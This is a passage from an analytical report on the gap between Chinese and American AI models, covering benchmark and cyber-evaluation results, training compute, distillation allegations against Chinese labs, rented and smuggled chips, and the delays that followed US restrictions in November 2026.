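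The two institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap as well. In 41 tasks that required attacking a web browser's software, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

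K3 looks closest to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index because agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58% of the index. The ECI is probably a better measure of general ability, but K3's ECI score of 155.5 is scaling01's own calculation from early results.

Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) puts the gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of many months. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2's ECI score of 144.6 was only 5% below GPT-5.2's 152.0, but OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, more than seven months earlier.

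Comparisons of released models also leave out models that American labs have but don't sell to everyone. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview by late February 2026, and the company announced it in April. According to scaling01's projection, Chinese models will match it around March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The real gap is therefore probably somewhat larger than the gap between public releases.

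### The gap in compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The difference in training compute between individual models is similar. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 in the table as speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
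| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

GPT-5 took about 14 times as much compute as Alibaba's model, and Grok 4 about 100 times as much. Grok 4 scored only two points higher than Alibaba's model, so compute alone is a poor guide to quality. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about as much compute as the two Chinese models but scored more than five points lower. OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it was giving away, but the Chinese labs clearly used their compute well.

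DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train V4-Pro, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, and CAISI found the two models about equally capable. But V4-Pro came out eight months later. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, those eight months account for a factor of 2.1, leaving a factor of a little over 3 unexplained. The remainder could come from DeepSeek's own efficiency, from training on other models' outputs, or from errors in the estimates. V4-Pro's figure also leaves out post-training, so the unexplained factor may be smaller.

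V4-Pro is also fairly cheap to run. CAISI compared it on seven benchmarks with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. V4-Pro cost less on five of them, and across all seven it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Inventing, copying or distilling

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether a lab with a tenth of its competitors' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying theirs, or training on their models' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps its competitors.

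Scarce compute may lead labs to invent more, because it pushes them to be efficient and because a failed gamble wastes less compute when training runs are small. But experiments take compute, and rich labs can pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that, if anything, rich labs innovate faster.

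Copying is common and can be quick. Within seven months, academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, before its full design was public. Their version scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original, and used about half as much compute. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs had reasoning models of their own within months.

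A lab that learns a rival's method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Rich labs can copy too, especially from labs that publish their methods and weights, as DeepSeek does. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for experiments, which suggests that copying hasn't saved them much experimentation.

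Epoch AI considers distillation the most helpful of the three. In the best-documented example, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples generated with its own R1, about 4 billion tokens in total.

| Model | Active weights (billion) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
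| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation replaced several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither is a good guide to general ability.

The essay relies on indirect evidence for broader ability. The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the full versions, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from this that distillation can reduce the compute needed to get close to a frontier model by several times, but not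 ten times. That would be enough to explain the leftover factor of about 3 for V4-Pro, though it doesn't show that distillation caused it.

Distillation has other limits. A small model can't learn everything a large one has learned, as the table shows, and distilled models may do well mainly on the benchmarks their developers aimed at. A lab can also keep its best model to itself. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning either, because there a model has to learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning to train on, while outsiders who use American models usually can't see all of those models' reasoning.

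### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each lab. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well. In September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). That total may include the Moonshot exchanges it had already reported.

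The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude (million) | Tokens (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 | 34 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 | 130 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 | 288 |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 | 230 |

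DeepSeek's share is tiny compared with the others', and smaller than the 4 billion tokens used in distilling R1. Its requests may still have been valuable. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces the kind of text that reasoning models are trained on. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

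Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through internet addresses, payment methods and other data about the requests. It says it matched some of this data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

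On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese AI company. They described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists the targets as versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but don't claim it directed them.

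The agencies also call V3's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. But most of the targeted models listed in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) came out after V3 and R1. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's distillation campaigns began in late 2024, when V3's training was nearly or already complete.

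The missing cost would also be small if it includes only what DeepSeek paid for the text. At $25 per million tokens, the 1.5 billion tokens in Anthropic's estimate would cost less than $40,000. The objection is stronger if it refers to the research that OpenAI or Anthropic paid for and DeepSeek could skip.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

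The accusers have published totals, dates and descriptions of methods, but not the account records that would let outsiders check these claims. Anthropic, which competes with these labs and supports export controls, argues that distillation explains much of their apparent success under those controls. Still, several American companies and three agencies have made similar accusations, and the details are specific enough that large-scale distillation very likely took place. How much it improved the Chinese models is much less clear, because nobody has published a comparison of one of them with and without the disputed data.

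Indirect evidence on that point is weak. Some researchers compare the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's poor cybersecurity results support the allegations. A distilled model could well be weak where American models refuse to help, but K3 would also be weak there if Moonshot had not trained it for such tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers distillation clearly part of K3's success but "nothing close to the whole story", since K3 is also a very large model.

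### What distillation can't explain

Training on Claude's answers can teach a model how to solve a programming problem, but it doesn't shrink the model's KV cache. MLA, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention save memory and arithmetic through the design of the models, and anyone can check those savings against the published weights and code.

The results of DeepSeek's controlled experiments are also hard to attribute to distillation. DeepSeek compared MLA with standard attention, and FP8 with 16-bit training, and in each comparison both models were trained on the same text. Any outputs of American models in that text would have helped both.

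Distillation matters more when a lab claims that a new model equals an older or larger one with less compute. V4.1-Flash matches the much larger V4-Pro, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better data. If some of that data came from stronger models, part of the apparent efficiency gain came from the compute those models' developers used.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Until November 2026, Chinese labs could legally train on Nvidia chips in other countries, and there is good evidence that some did. Constantin describes Moonshot as especially dependent on rented chips abroad. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that such chips were decisive for K3. Huxiu likewise reports that most of Moonshot's pre-training runs on rented chips. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor,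 Malaysia, according to a story linked in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The labs haven't published how many chips they rent, and most of these details come from unnamed sources.

Moonshot used rented chips for K3, so the model is a poor example of what a lab can do under a shortage. Moonshot hasn't published K3's training compute, but if it used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, 33 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have needed most of a year for that. K3's improvement over K2 therefore probably came in good part from extra compute, as well as from the new attention design.

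Chip smuggling is better documented in general than for any particular lab. In October 2025, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as in V3's cluster. The case doesn't establish which labs, if any, used the chips.

Whether DeepSeek has smuggled H100s is still disputed. Its documented chips were enough to develop V3 and R1, but it's unclear whether they were enough for V4, because DeepSeek hasn't accounted for all the compute it used to develop that model.

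### The delays of November 2026

In late 2026, Chinese labs began to lose access to both rented chips and American models' outputs. The US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. If the labs' own methods were enough to keep them close to the frontier, these restrictions should do them little harm.

Reuters reported, in a story The Business Times carried on 26 November, that Z.ai and Moonshot were both in difficulty. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually took six months between major models. It expected to take 12 or more if it lost all overseas compute, which would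 put Kimi K4 around mid-2027.

Moonshot reportedly responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models and looking for chips in Europe and from Chinese manufacturers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

GLM-5.5's delay isn't good evidence of the chip rule's effect, because Z.ai missed its target within days of the rule taking effect, and data centres already serving Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence. Distillation safeguards are a more plausible cause, but large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and the account comes from a single unnamed person. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened.

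If the forecast is right, though, Moonshot would need twice as long without foreign chips, so it can't have made up for the shortage through efficiency alone. A six-month delay could also roughly double K3's estimated gap on the ECI if American labs kept up their pace. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a more moderate figure of up to nine months behind.

However, an efficient design gave Z.ai something to release while its larger model was late. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion thanks to a new design. Z.ai must have developed the design before the new rule took effect, so the rule didn't prompt it.

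The labs depend on foreign chips to different degrees, so the coming months should be more informative. If Moonshot falls behind while DeepSeek, which owns much of its hardware, keeps its pace, the likely reason would be losing access to rented chips. If all the labs slow down, including those with enough chips, the safeguards against distillation would be a better explanation.

Chinese labs were already short of chips for serving users. Moonshot ran out of capacity for K3 after launching it in July, and DeepSeek capped free use in November even though it had done much to reduce the compute that long conversations need. Efficiency alone may not end such shortages, because cheaper models also attract more use. Anthropic has far more compute and still limits its customers' use of Claude, so usage limits alone don't show how much harm the export controls have done.
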